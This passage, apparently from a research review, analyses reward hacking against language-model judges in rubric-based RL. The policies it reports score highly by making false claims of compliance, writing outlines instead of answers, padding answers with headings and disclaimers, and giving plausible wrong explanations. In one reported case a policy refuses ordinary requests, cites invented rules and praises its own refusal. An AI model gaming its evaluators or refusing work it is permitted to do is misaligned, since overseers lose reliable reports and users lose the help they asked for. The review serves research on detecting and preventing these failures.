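Nearly all of the loss came from the judge's new verdicts, which lowered the overall mean to 0.422. The researchers then removed credit wherever the quotation was missing or contained only a heading or a request for content, which lowered the mean by just another 0.018. Qwen3-32B therefore seems able to notice missing content when it is prompted for evidence, whereas the original prompt required only a list of true and false.

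### How strict was the regrading?

The distilled policy's score fell by only 0.005, which Wang, Shi and colleagues treat as a sign that it did little reward hacking. But they regraded only 1.7% of its answers, so the mean would have fallen by just 0.017 even if every one of those had dropped from full credit to zero. The small fall mostly reflects how few claims the search found, and it shows almost nothing about how the stricter prompt would grade ordinary answers.

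The distilled policy's few flagged answers lost roughly 0.3 each. If those answers were sound and just contained a suspicious phrase, the stricter prompt might lower any answer's score by about 0.3, and only about half of the 0.57 would be due to false claims. If they were exploits too, the 0.3 doesn't measure the prompt's general strictness. Regrading every answer from both policies, along with answers from before training, would show which explanation is right.

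The difference between the methods was much smaller with a second judge, GPT-4o-mini. Its prompt also required quotations, and it graded every answer to 500 held-out questions, including the flagged answers.

| | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 0.606 | 0.682 |
| Fine-tuning, then GRPO | 0.682 | 0.815 |
| Distillation only | 0.642 | 0.705 |
| Distillation, then GRPO | 0.735 | 0.829 |

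The distilled policies lead by 0.053 and 0.014 here, compared with 0.485 after Qwen3-32B's regrading. GPT-4o-mini also scored the fine-tuned policies higher after GRPO than before.

The two results are hard to compare because the judges graded different answers. GPT-4o-mini graded one answer per held-out question, while Qwen3-32B regraded answers from training, where there were eight per question, sampled with more randomness. GPT-4o-mini's prompt also set a stricter condition for withdrawing credit, allowing it only after the judge had classified the whole answer, with high confidence, as a confirmed case of reward hacking. The evidence that the fine-tuned policy exploited the judge is strong, but the size of the inflation is uncertain.

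### Full marks for every answer to a question

At step 600, all eight of the fine-tuned policy's answers received full credit in 41.2% of groups, so at least 41.2% of its answers received full credit. The search flagged all but 24.8% of answers, so at least 16% of all answers were flagged and also received full credit.

The judge must have given full marks consistently on some questions and much less often on others. All eight answers received full marks in 41.2% of groups. If every answer had the same independent chance of full marks, that chance would have to be 89.5% to produce this result, and the mean score would be at least 0.895. The actual mean was 0.830.

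These figures show that scores were saturated at the maximum on about two-fifths of the questions. They do not establish a high-score mode, because the study gives no histogram and the answers in the remaining groups averaged about 0.71. That average could come from separate clusters of low and perfect scores, or from scores spread evenly between them. The regrading doesn't resolve this, because unflagged answers kept their scores by design, so the losses would fall into two groups whatever the original distribution was.

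In a saturated group, a response that includes the derivation scores no higher than one that only claims to include it, although a length penalty or another part of the reward may still give them different total rewards.

### The instruction to maximise the score

The teacher's prompt may have introduced the claims. It told the teacher to maximise its total score under the rubric and not to mention the rubric, points or scoring. Wang, Shi and colleagues suggest that some of the teacher's answers contained claims of compliance alongside real content, that the policy learned both, and that GRPO then reinforced the claims because the judge accepted them as evidence. The distilled policy never trained on the teacher's complete answers, so it had less chance to learn such claims.

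This fits Lyu and colleagues' finding that exploitation depends partly on how often the policy already writes a phrase. Wang, Shi and colleagues do not report a direct test, which would be to count the claims in the teacher's answers and train again after removing them.

A revised prompt asked the teacher for a complete answer based on the rubric and left out the instruction to maximise the score. The policy then learned to write outlines. Asked why solid-state drives don't need defragmentation, it produced bullet points telling the reader to provide a quantitative example and discuss the performance implications. The judge gave this outline all 30 points. Removing the instruction did not prevent exploitation. It may have changed which exploit the policy found, but with only one run for each prompt, the difference could also be due to chance.

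The outline search flagged answers with at least five bullets that begin with words such as "Discuss" or "Provide", so it could also catch legitimate advice. It is unclear whether the researchers regraded only the flagged answers in this run. If they did, each flagged answer lost about 0.74 on average, more than the original mean of 0.677. Outlines would then have scored well above the other answers before regrading and kept very little of their score afterwards. If the researchers regraded everything, other answers accounted for part of the fall. The published figures show inflated means but not whether the outlines formed a separate cluster of scores.

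### Claims of compliance that broke the instructions

A claim of compliance can violate an instruction. If a user asks for all-lowercase text, an otherwise correct answer fails when the policy adds "This response meets all requirements" at the end. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, describe a policy that failed in this general way.

Liu and Wang trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with several rubric-based reward models. Two of these, Rubric-RM and Rubric-ARM, compare answers in pairs and judge them by reading. Their own system, ReVeR, scores each answer separately and can run short programs to check it. The table compares the policies after GRPO with the original model. Of ReVeR's two versions, it includes the one whose policy had the higher average benchmark score.

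| | Original model | Rubric-RM | Rubric-ARM | ReVeR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers ending in a summary or self-assessment (of 541) | 10 | 17 | 133 | 23 |
| Of these, explicit claims of compliance | 1 | 1 | 56 | 2 |
| Answers opening with a heading or bold line (of 541) | 17 | 58 | 117 | 43 |
| IFEval accuracy, strict | 72.1% | 75.0% | 63.4% | 76.0% |
| IFEval accuracy, loose | 74.5% | 78.6% | 75.4% | 79.1% |
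| MulDimIF accuracy | 51.7% | 51.3% | 39.3% | 55.6% |
| Arena-Hard score | 52.9 | 56.0 | 62.0 | 56.0 |
| Arena-Hard score with style control | 53.1 | 54.0 | 55.6 | 54.6 |

IFEval and MulDimIF test whether a model follows explicit instructions. The first three rows count features of the IFEval answers. On MulDimIF, 228 of the Rubric-ARM policy's 1,200 answers contained a statement of compliance, compared with 14 for the original model. The policy also failed 63% of the benchmark's capitalisation constraints, compared with 4% for the original model.

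IFEval's loose scoring also tests each answer without its first line, without its last line and without Markdown emphasis. This restored 12 points of the Rubric-ARM policy's accuracy and put it slightly above the original model. Many of the answers satisfied the instructions but failed strict scoring because of what the policy had added around them. Loose scoring removes headings and closing claims together, so it cannot show how much each lowered accuracy.

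On Arena-Hard, where a language model judges the answers, the same policy gained 9.1 points, but only 2.5 after controlling for length and formatting. Those 2.5 points could reflect better content, the claims of compliance or other cues. The policy with planted self-praise had also done well on Arena-Hard while getting worse on other benchmarks.

Pairwise judging alone doesn't explain the behaviour, since the Rubric-RM policy made only one explicit claim of compliance on IFEval. Rubric-ARM was also the more accurate judge on reward-model benchmarks, the usual test, where it chose the preferred answer 66.3% of the time against 63.9% for Rubric-RM. Its policy got worse only when new answers were scored continually during training. When DPO was used to train the policy on Rubric-ARM's choices between fixed pairs of the policy's own initial answers, the policy reached a strict accuracy of 73.9%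 on IFEval and gained 0.6 points on Arena-Hard. This is consistent with the formatting experiments, in which repeated rounds of new answers strengthened a bias. However, Liu and Wang trained each policy only once.

The published data for this policy show a higher average score on Arena-Hard and a change in behaviour, but no distribution of scores. About a quarter of its IFEval answers ended with a summary or self-assessment. If the policy behaved similarly on Arena-Hard, answers with such endings may have produced most of the gain there, but Liu and Wang don't report their scores separately.

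### Checking the answer with a program

ReVeR divides a rubric into hard rules, such as a word limit, and principles, such as useful coverage. A hard rule scores 0 or 1 and a principle scores from 0 to 100. The total is

$$S = h + \frac{\bar{s}}{101}$$

where $h$ is the number of hard rules the answer meets and $\bar{s}$ is its average score on the principles. The second term is always below 1, so even perfect scores on every principle cannot make up for one broken hard rule. Confident or well-formatted prose can therefore raise the total by less than a point, unless it also persuades the judge that a hard rule has been met.

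ReVeR's judge can write and run up to three Python programs per answer to check rules that depend on counting or matching text. In one example, the user asks for a college recommendation in which the letter p appears at least 15 times. One answer contains 16 and the other 13. ReVeR's judge counts them with a program and picks the answer with 16 in all six runs. Rubric-ARM applies the same rule by reading and picks the answer with 13 in all six comparisons.

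Liu and Wang argue that a claim of compliance cannot change the result of a count. This is true of mechanical rules, but it may not be why their policies made so few claims. ReVeR's judge is also instructed not to reward headings or confident wording by themselves, and to treat a required property as absent without enough evidence for it. ReVeR also differs from Rubric-ARM in its training data and in scoring one answer at a time. Training a policy against the same judge without Python would isolate the effect of the programs, but Liu and Wang did not try it.

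Programs also offer little help with the missing derivation of the Boltzmann distribution, because a short script cannot check whether a text contains a valid derivation. The judge has to find the relevant passage and assess it.

ReVeR's results also show that scores can form two clusters without any exploit. On reward-model benchmarks, Liu and Wang plotted the scores their judge gave to individual principles. With one version of the rubrics, 19% of the scores for rejected answers were below 10 and 28% were 80 or higher. These answers came from existing benchmarks, so a policy trained against ReVeR could not have produced the pattern. A histogram from the end of training therefore needs to be compared with one from the start.

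### When the reference judge shares the weakness

Researchers often detect reward hacking by comparing the training judge with a stronger one. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found a case in which the stronger judge was also wrong. Their design follows Gao and colleagues' experiments with "gold" reward models. The gold-standard judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that scored answers from 0 to 9. They used its scores to train smaller Qwen3 judges, which then supplied the reward for three policies.

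Some of the small judges predicted a score directly. Others reasoned first, and the main version of these learned from gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning. The table gives agreement with gpt-oss-120b as Krippendorff's alpha, where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

| Judge used in training | Agreement with gpt-oss-120b | Policies' final scores from gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Low |
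| Qwen3-14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 89.7 | Low |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning learned without gpt-oss-120b's traces | 86.0 | Low |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning learned from gpt-oss-120b's traces | 85.9 | High |
| Qwen3-8B, reasoning learned from gpt-oss-120b's traces | 89.3 | High |

A judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b on ordinary answers did not predict how highly gpt-oss-120b would rate the policies trained against that judge. The 4B reasoning judge agreed with gpt-oss-120b less often than the 14B judge without reasoning did, yet only the 4B judge led to policies that gpt-oss-120b rated highly. Most policies trained against judges without reasoning reached the maximum reward of 9, but their scores from gpt-oss-120b eventually fell. Larger judges delayed the fall, but neither size nor a KL penalty prevented it.

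The high scores in the last two rows went to poor answers. Liu, Yu and colleagues inspected 100 outputs of a Llama-3.1-8B policy trained with the 4B reasoning judge. In every one, the policy refused an ordinary request, cited an invented rule against it, and added a passage praising the refusal. When a user asked for an essay on habits that lead to success, gpt-oss-120b gave such a refusal a 9, and its reasoning repeated the answer's self-description almost word for word.

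The self-assessment was only one part of the template, which also included text designed to look like the end of the answer. Nobody tested the parts separately, so the result doesn't show how many points the self-assessment added. It does show that a policy can combine claimed verification with other tricks to fool a judge much stronger than the one used in training. One plausible explanation is that the small judges copied gpt-oss-120b's weaknesses along with its reasoning, so a policy that exploited a small judge could also exploit gpt-oss-120b.

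The strategy also worked on GPT-4.1, the judge for Arena-Hard-V2. The Llama policy scored 89.6% in creative writing, higher than Gemini 2.5, but only 39.1% on the benchmark's hard prompts. A second Llama policy, trained with a pairwise reasoning judge, scored 90.8% in creative writing and 86.2% on hard prompts, close to OpenAI's o3. Its answers added requirements the user had never stated and repeatedly praised their own quality. GPT-4.1 tended to treat the added requirements as the user's own, which counted against the competing answer.

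The second policy's scores include style control. Without it, the policy won more than 95% of comparisons, so the adjustment removed only a small part of its advantage. The same kind of adjustment removed most of the gain for Liu and Wang's policy, which used more headings and bold openings.

The training judges' scores were close to the maximum. If a policy averages 8.9 out of 9, at most 10% of its answers can score 8 or less. Nearly all outputs also used the template by the time of the inspection. If the 100 inspected outputs were a random sample, at least 97% of all outputs probably used it.

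It is less clear how the scores reached the ceiling. With the distilled reasoning judges, gpt-oss-120b's scores for the policies rose slowly for about 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster, as they would if a template spread along an S-shaped curve. This is the best evidence in the three studies that a high-score mode took over. But the curves are averages over about 1,000 test questions, so only histograms from the middle of training could show whether two clusters of scores coexisted.

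### Telling the judge to discount self-praise

Developers can also put a rule against self-praise into the judge's instructions. *Kimi K2* (2025), the technical report on Moonshot's open-weight model, describes a joint reinforcement-learning stage with real and synthetic environments. *How Kimi K2 RL'ed Qualitative Data to Write Better* (2025) reports that, for tasks without a checkable answer, one instance of the model compared pairs of the model's own responses using three rubrics. DigitalOcean, a cloud-computing company, lists "no initial praise" and "no justification" among the rubrics' rules.

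If the second rule covers sentences that explain why a response is good, claiming success should make a response lose some comparisons, and training should make such claims rarer. The rules show that Moonshot wanted to discourage this style, but not how common it was or how it affected the distribution of scores. A broad ban on justification could also discourage useful explanations of how an answer was checked. The regrading prompts of Wang, Shi and colleagues avoid this by rejecting only claims without content.

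Warning the judge does not always work. Liu, Yu and colleagues had already added a rule and formatting safeguards against manipulative answers after seeing them in a preliminary experiment. When the new template appeared, they rewrote the prompt several times to target it, but gpt-oss-120b still failed to detect it. When Qwen3-32B, a smaller model, had to quote evidence, it withdrew most of the credit from answers that claimed to include a derivation but did not. The answers it judged were less manipulative, so the contrast does not prove that asking for quotations works better than a warning.

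Wang, Shi and colleagues used quotations only to grade finished answers and kept the original prompt for the reward. A judge that requires quotations during training would remove the incentive to make unsupported claims, but a policy could learn to write sentences that are easy to quote and still wrong.

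## Policies that learned structure and coverage instead of accuracy

A policy can get credit from a judge for wrong content by adding headings and extra sections, or by mentioning every topic that a rubric might list, without making any claim about its own answers.

### A sudden rise in accepted answers

*When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes an exploit that appeared by accident while Su was comparing four reward mixtures on four small models (16 training runs). In one run, Su used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B only on HotpotQA, a set of factual questions. GPT-4o compared each answer with a reference answer and marked it correct, incorrect or not attempted, and only "correct" earned a reward.

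Little changed for about 400 steps. Then, within a few hundred steps, the share of answers that GPT-4o accepted rose from about 30% to 95% on HotpotQA and from about 5% to 95% on SimpleQA, another set of factual questions, which Su never used in training. None of the other 15 runs showed such a jump.

Su examined the final policy's answers to 150 questions from each dataset. GPT-4o accepted 31.3% of the SimpleQA answers, but a text search found the reference answer, or its main words, in only 6.7%. The same search found a match in 8.0% of the original model's answers. On HotpotQA, GPT-4o accepted 50.7% of the final policy's answers, and the search found a match in 16.0%. The search may miss correct paraphrases, but it found a match in seven of the eight SimpleQA answers that GPT-4o accepted from the original model, so paraphrases probably explain little of the gap. Su does not explain why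 these acceptance rates are so far below the 95% on the training curves.

GPT-4o graded the same answers five more times and gave 95% to 97% of them the same verdict every time, so noise does not explain the false credit either.

The policy's answers had become longer and more structured. On HotpotQA, 59% contained third-level headings, compared with at most 22% in any other run. An invented "Key context" section appeared in 55%, compared with at most 13% in any other run. Such a section adds claims, so it is more than a surface cue, although Su argues that these features leave the factual content unchanged.

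### Reformatting the same answers

Su then had GPT-4o add headings, bullets and other structure to existing answers without changing the answers themselves. Su judged the reformatted answers again. A second test used a different reformatter, which Su calls "GPT-5 (o3)". The table shows the percentage of answers that GPT-4o accepted.

| Policy | Dataset | Original format | Reformatted by GPT-4o | Reformatted by GPT-5 |
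|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | SimpleQA | 5.3 | 17.3 | 20.0 |
| Trained on maths | SimpleQA | 3.3 | 14.7 | – |
| Trained on a mixture | SimpleQA | 4.7 | 16.7 | 22.0 |
| Trained on HotpotQA | SimpleQA | 31.3 | 41.3 | 30.0 |
| Before training | HotpotQA | 24.0 | 31.3 | 36.0 |
| Trained on a mixture | HotpotQA | 24.0 | 36.7 | 39.3 |
| Trained on HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 50.7 | 46.7 | 45.3 |

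For every policy except the exploiting one, reformatting raised the acceptance rate by 7 to 17 points. The exploiting policy's rate fell in three of its four tests, which Su attributes to its format already being close to the best one for this judge. But the drops amounted to only two to eight answers, and in the fourth test the rate rose 10 points, almost as much as for the other policies.

As in Reber and colleagues' experiments, the reformatter may have made unrequested changes, such as correcting a wrong name or date, removing a hedge or adding supporting detail. The original model's 12-point gain on SimpleQA comes from 18 answers, so even a few corrections would matter. GPT-5's larger gains could come from better formatting or from more corrections, since a stronger model may know more answers. Su does not report checking the reformatted answers against the references. A more direct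 test would be to remove the structure from the exploiting policy's answers and check whether their acceptance rate falls.

Reformatting explains only part of the exploit, even if we take its measured effect at face value. Reformatting added 7 to 15 points to the original model's acceptance rates, while training on HotpotQA added 26 points on SimpleQA and 27 on HotpotQA. The rest could come from the invented context, the extra length, or details of the format that the reformatters did not reproduce.

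The judge only accepts or rejects, so there is no distribution of scores to inspect. The long flat start and sudden rise match the S-shaped curve expected from a spreading template, and Liu and colleagues saw a similar pattern in their runs. But Su does not compare acceptance rates for answers with and without the new format, so the takeover is an inference from averages.

Su later switched to a five-line prompt that has the grader check only whether the predicted answer is equivalent to the reference, and has seen no reward hacking since. That could be chance, because only 1 run in 16 went wrong with the old prompt. At that rate, the probability of seeing no failures by chance falls below 5% only after about 47 runs, and Su does not say how many there were.

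Added structure may also break instructions. Liu and Wang's Rubric-RM policy, which added headings but almost no claims of compliance, failed 34% of MulDimIF's capitalisation constraints, compared with 4% for the original model. Liu and Wang did not test whether the headings caused these failures.

### Judge errors and incomplete rubrics

A rubric score can rise without a matching improvement in the answer for two reasons. The judge may credit criteria that the answer does not meet, or the rubric may omit something important, so that even a perfect judge rewards a worse answer. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) measured these problems separately. To measure the first, a panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same answers with the same rubrics as the training judge. To measure the second, strong judges compared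 answers without seeing a rubric.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO on medical and science questions, using either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. Before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with it on 92% of the criteria in each field.

With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the training reward kept rising after the panel's score had levelled off. On medical questions, the panel's score rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250 and was 0.36 at step 450. The score on HealthBench, which has its own rubrics and used another judge, followed the same pattern, rising from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200 and then losing about a fifth of that gain. With GPT-OSS-120B as the training judge, the HealthBench score reached 0.319 and stayed close to that.

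Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues examined the criteria that the training judge had newly credited. The exploitation rate is the weighted share of these criteria that all three panel members rejected.

| Training judge | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The rate rose by a similar amount when they trained 14B and 32B policies on the medical questions with GPT-4o-mini.

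The rate can rise even if the judge makes no more errors than before. Suppose the judge newly credits 100 criteria, 40 of them wrongly, for a rate of 40%. Later, when the policy has fewer real improvements left to make, the judge newly credits 60 criteria, again 40 of them wrongly, and the rate rises to 67%.

The lower rates for GPT-OSS-120B are also hard to interpret as error rates. In a separate comparison, it agreed with medical and science experts about as well as the panel members did. Some of the credits the panel rejected may therefore have been right, although this is less likely because all three members had to reject a credit.

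Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 false credits by the judge's mistake. In 36% of them, the answer met only part of a multi-part criterion. In 35%, the judge credited something the answer implied or left out, and in 29% it accepted a loosely related statement. These shares barely changed during training or between judges, so false credit did not come to depend on one kind of mistake. That is consistent with an upward drift, but the categories describe only the judge's errors, so a policy could cause all three kinds with a single template that briefly mentions every relevant topic.

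### Better coverage and lower quality

The stronger judge did not solve the second problem. After the medical run with GPT-OSS-120B, rubric-based judges preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of prompts, while judges without a rubric preferred the original model's on 78.4%.

In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) used the same model and medical dataset, with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B as the training judge, and found an even larger conflict. Rubric coverage, the weighted share of criteria met, rose from 22.6% to 35.7%, but GPT-5.4 preferred the trained policy to the original model in only 3.1% of comparisons. The average answer grew from 2,432 to 9,195 characters, close to the 2,000-token limit.

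Both studies had judges without rubrics rate the answers from 1 to 7. The table shows the change from the original model. The last column gives results for a policy trained with a modified reward, described below.

| | Mahmoud and colleagues | Ryu and colleagues, coverage reward | Ryu and colleagues, modified reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 | +0.51 | +0.90 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 | −1.13 | −0.09 |
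| Conciseness | −2.91 | −4.44 | −1.09 |
| Relevance | −1.10 | −1.90 | −0.08 |
| Safety | −0.15 | −0.48 | +0.60 |
| Overall | −1.02 | −1.65 | +0.26 |

With the coverage reward, only completeness improved, which the weighting of the rubrics helps to explain. In a sample of medical rubrics, Mahmoud and colleagues found that 90% of the weight was on criteria that reward the presence of something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and only 9% was on criteria that reward correctness or the absence of a fault. During training, the share of presence criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of other criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

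The rubric-free judges' instructions also contributed to the result. Judges were to prefer a short, accurate answer to a long list with several errors, and to base the factual correctness score on the number of false claims. An answer with 10 claims and one error would score about 5, while one with 40 claims and four errors would score about 3, although both have the same error rate. In the medical run, answers that met more presence criteria tended to contain more false claims, but the proportion of false claims was no higher.

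The choice of prompt can reverse such a comparison. One of Ryu and colleagues' experimental policies beat the original model in 20.7% of comparisons under this prompt and in 88.6% under another. They did not report how the policy with the plain coverage reward did under the second prompt, so the evidence that answers became longer and contained more errors is stronger than the evidence that they became worse overall.

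### How widely the gains were spread

Mahmoud and colleagues published averages and scatter plots, but not the distribution of scores per answer. The total gain of 13.5 points can still be broken down by type of criterion. Multiplying each type's weight by its average improvement gives about 6 points for specific factual statements, 3 for lists of items and 3 for safety disclaimers. Criteria for style and communication added only 0.6. Disclaimers made up a far larger share of the gain than their 8% share of the weight, and a policy can add the same disclaimer to almost any medical answer.

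The gains were also spread over many prompts. If a quarter of the answers had clearly improved and the judges had chosen at random on the rest, the rubric-based judges would have preferred the trained policy on about 63% of prompts. Reaching 85.8% requires clear gains on about 72%. A small subset of high-scoring answers therefore can't explain the result at the end of training, though a template that had spread to most answers by then could.

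Some of the answers Ryu and colleagues published look like templates. One medical answer ends with a farewell signed "Qwen", then starts another section that repeats the same advice. A physics answer correctly calculates the work done around a circle as 2π, then adds a "verification" step that wrongly calls the force conservative. A conservative force would do zero work around the circle, but the answer keeps 2π. These examples show that the policy could produce such answers, but not how often it did.

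### Rewarding precision as well as coverage

The modified reward of Ryu and colleagues combines coverage $R$ with precision $P$, the share of sentences that are both factually correct and necessary:

$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,P R}{\beta^2 P + R}$$

A larger $\beta$ gives coverage more weight. With $\beta = 1$, an answer with coverage 0.8 and precision 0.2 scores 0.32. Removing half of its sentences, all unnecessary, raises precision to 0.4 and the score to 0.53.

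The training judge decides which sentences are necessary by matching each one to the criteria it helps to meet. Each criterion has one point of credit, divided equally among the sentences matched to it, and a sentence counts as necessary only if its total credit is high enough. Repeating a point therefore leaves less credit for each sentence that makes it.

With $\beta = 1$, precision was 53.2%, compared with 25.5% for the plain coverage reward, and coverage was only slightly lower (32.5% versus 35.7%). Answers averaged 3,533 characters, and GPT-5.4 preferred them to the original model's in 68.0% of comparisons. However, the reward counts a useful sentence as unnecessary if no criterion covers it.

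### Dropping criteria at random

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent exploitation by varying which criteria counted toward the reward. At every training step, they removed about 30% or 50% of a question's criteria, using the same selection for all answers in a group. A trick that satisfies only one criterion then adds nothing to the reward on steps where that criterion is removed.

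Randomly dropping criteria does not change which answers are ahead on average, but it makes a lead less reliable when it comes from only a few criteria. Suppose one answer leads its group by 4 points on a single criterion, and another leads by 1 point on each of four. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being dropped, both keep an average lead of 2 points, but the standard deviation is 2 for the first answer and 1 for the second. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not a proven mechanism. It also suggests a limit to dropping criteria, since a template that satisfies many of them at once would keep most of its advantage.

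GPT-4o-mini supplied the training reward, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the policies' answers to separate benchmark questions every 20 steps. Without dropout, the score Claude gave the 8B policy on medical questions peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's score for the same answers rose to 72%. On science questions, Claude's score fell from 67.5% to about 46%. The table gives Claude's average scores, in percent, over steps 400 to 600.

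| | Medical, no dropout | Medical, 30% | Medical, 50% | Science, no dropout | Science, 30% | Science, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 |

For the 8B policy, 50% dropout also reduced the share of criteria that GPT-4o-mini credited but Claude rejected, from 40.4% to 37.2% on medical questions and from 37.3% to 29.5% on science questions.

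The medical gains are small compared with the variation between runs. Yang and colleagues repeated only one run, the 4B medical run with 50% dropout. The first run averaged 26.2%, as in the table, but the second averaged 23.1%, about the same as without dropout. The 8B policy gained more on science questions, 6 to 7 points, but each gain comes from a single run.

A variant that drops similar criteria together did better than ordinary dropout in all six comparisons, by 0.8 to 2.8 points. The largest gain comes from the second runs of the 4B medical policy. In the first runs, the variant scored 1.1 points lower.

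Yang and colleagues do not publish how scores were distributed across answers, but the average reward late in training was between 92% and 98% in every run. At an average of 98%, at most a fifth of the answers could have scored 90% or less. Without dropout, the answers late in training were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, and every science answer from that stage reached the length limit. This convergence suggests that most answers came to follow a template, but it does not show whether the answers that followed it first formed a separate high-scoring group.

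Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. On science questions, the 8B policy with 50% dropout still fell from a peak of 69.8% to about 53%. If the run without dropout had been stopped at its peak, it would have kept a score of 67.5%. But developers cannot identify the peak from the training reward, and regular grading by a strong judge is expensive.

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that doesn't require a judge. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sample answers, and compare the probabilities that the policy assigns to those answers with and without the rubric. The gap narrows as the policy learns to write such answers without seeing the rubric. In all four main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score.

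## Self-play that produced wrong answers without surface cues

A judge can also accept a wrong answer because its content is plausible. The wrong derivation in the algebra example, "2x − 3 = 10, so 2x = 13 and x = 6.5", looks right even without a heading, confident phrase or claim of verification. If a judge without a reference answer misses such errors, training a policy against it could make the policy's mistakes harder to spot without adding any surface cue.

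### Explanations that fit a wrong answer

*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested plausibility by keeping an answer fixed and changing its explanation. GPT-5.4 mini answered 180 questions about medical images, charts and photographs, and got 96 wrong. Fourteen judges then assessed each answer from the image, without a reference answer.

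On average, the judges rejected 42.4% of the wrong answers when given no explanation and 29.7% when given an ordinary one. They also rejected fewer correct answers, down from 23.3% to 12.6%, so the explanations made them more lenient in general.

Two other results suggest that the content of the explanations mattered more than their style. Explanations written with persuasion techniques had about the same effect as ordinary ones, and the more rhetorical techniques worked no better than the less rhetorical ones. Generic text that sounded like an explanation but didn't address the question made the judges slightly stricter. Explanations didn't affect every judge the same way, and Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna rejected more wrong answers when they saw one.

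### A model that judged its own answers

While these results concern finished answers, Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, examined what happens when a model trains on a judge's verdicts. In the main experiment, Qwen3-4B wrote four answers to each of 128 school maths questions from GSM8K, then scored each answer from 0 to 1 without a reference. A score of at least 0.5 counted as acceptance. The model then trained with DPO, a method that learns from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, using pairs of one answer the judge had accepted and one it had rejected. The cycle ran twice.

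The policy had to return its final answer and a short reasoning trace in a fixed data format, with its usual thinking mode switched off, which kept its accuracy low. A program measured that accuracy by comparing each final answer with the one in the dataset. The results were never shown to the judge or used in training.

On 1,319 test questions, the share of answers the judge accepted rose from 71.6% to 93.8%, averaged over three runs, while accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%. The gap between acceptance and accuracy was already about 51 percentage points before training, and self-play added about 23, bringing it to about 74.

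On a subset of 128 questions, the original, untrained judge accepted 65% of the policy's wrong answers before self-play and 89% afterwards, so the inflation didn't come only from the judge becoming more lenient. Zhou also ran a control that took the reward from the hidden check instead of the judge. The gap then changed by less than 0.01, and accuracy rose by 3 points. The control shows that the judge's verdicts caused the inflation, but not whether the judge was responding to plausible content or to surface cues.

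### Other judges accepted the same errors

Zhou had other models judge the same answers. The table shows the percentage of wrong answers that each judge accepted in one of the three runs. The panel accepted an answer only if Qwen3-4B, Gemma and Llama all did.

| Judge | Before self-play | After self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 65.1 | 90.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 58.5 | 83.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9 | 76.6 |
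| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4 | 91.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0 | 56.8 |
| Panel of three | 43.8 | 55.2 |

The panel's final rate averaged 65% over the three runs. Zhou attributes this to a blind spot that the judges share, but the table suggests that individual leniency explains more of it. If the judges had made their mistakes independently, they would still have jointly accepted 0.906 × 0.918 × 0.568, or 47%, of the wrong answers. Shared errors account for the rest.

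Using the panel as the reward raised the share of wrong answers the panel accepted from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by Qwen3-14B, which was not on the panel, rose from 56% to 85%.

Both explanations are consistent with the errors fooling other judges. Judges from different developers often share a bias toward bold type and lists, so a policy that had learned a surface cue from one judge could fool the others too.

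### Does a shorter answer rule out surface cues?

The main evidence against surface cues is that the accepted wrong answers became shorter on average, which suggests that the policy was not padding them. Zhou describes these answers as "structurally clean but arithmetically wrong". The fixed data format also left little room for headings and lists, so scores can be inflated even when a policy has few opportunities to use formatting.

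This doesn't rule out the other cues. An answer can drop twenty words of working and still add "this is correct", and a tidy structure might also have influenced the judge. Zhou reports no counts of hedges, assertive phrases or claims of verification, and no test with edited answers.

*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* by Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) shows that a policy can pad its answers while making them shorter. The policy explained why an access-control program had allowed or blocked a request, and the researchers could compute exactly which of ten features had determined the decision. One flawed verifier checked whether the features in the explanation were sufficient for the decision, but did not penalise irrelevant ones. In two training runs, the number of cited features rose from 6.0 to 7.5 and from 5.1 to 8.6, while the explanations shrank from 65 to 57 words and from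 68 to 58. Their true quality fell from 0.73 to 0.67 in the first run and to 0.64 in the second.

The shortening also didn't recur when Zhou repeated the experiment with Gemma-3-12B as the policy. Acceptance rose in three of five runs, and in those three the answers became longer. Surface cues may not be necessary for inflation, but the evidence doesn't show that they were absent. To settle this, an experimenter could rewrite the accepted wrong answers in a uniform plain style and have the judge assess them again.

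### Why the gap depends on accuracy

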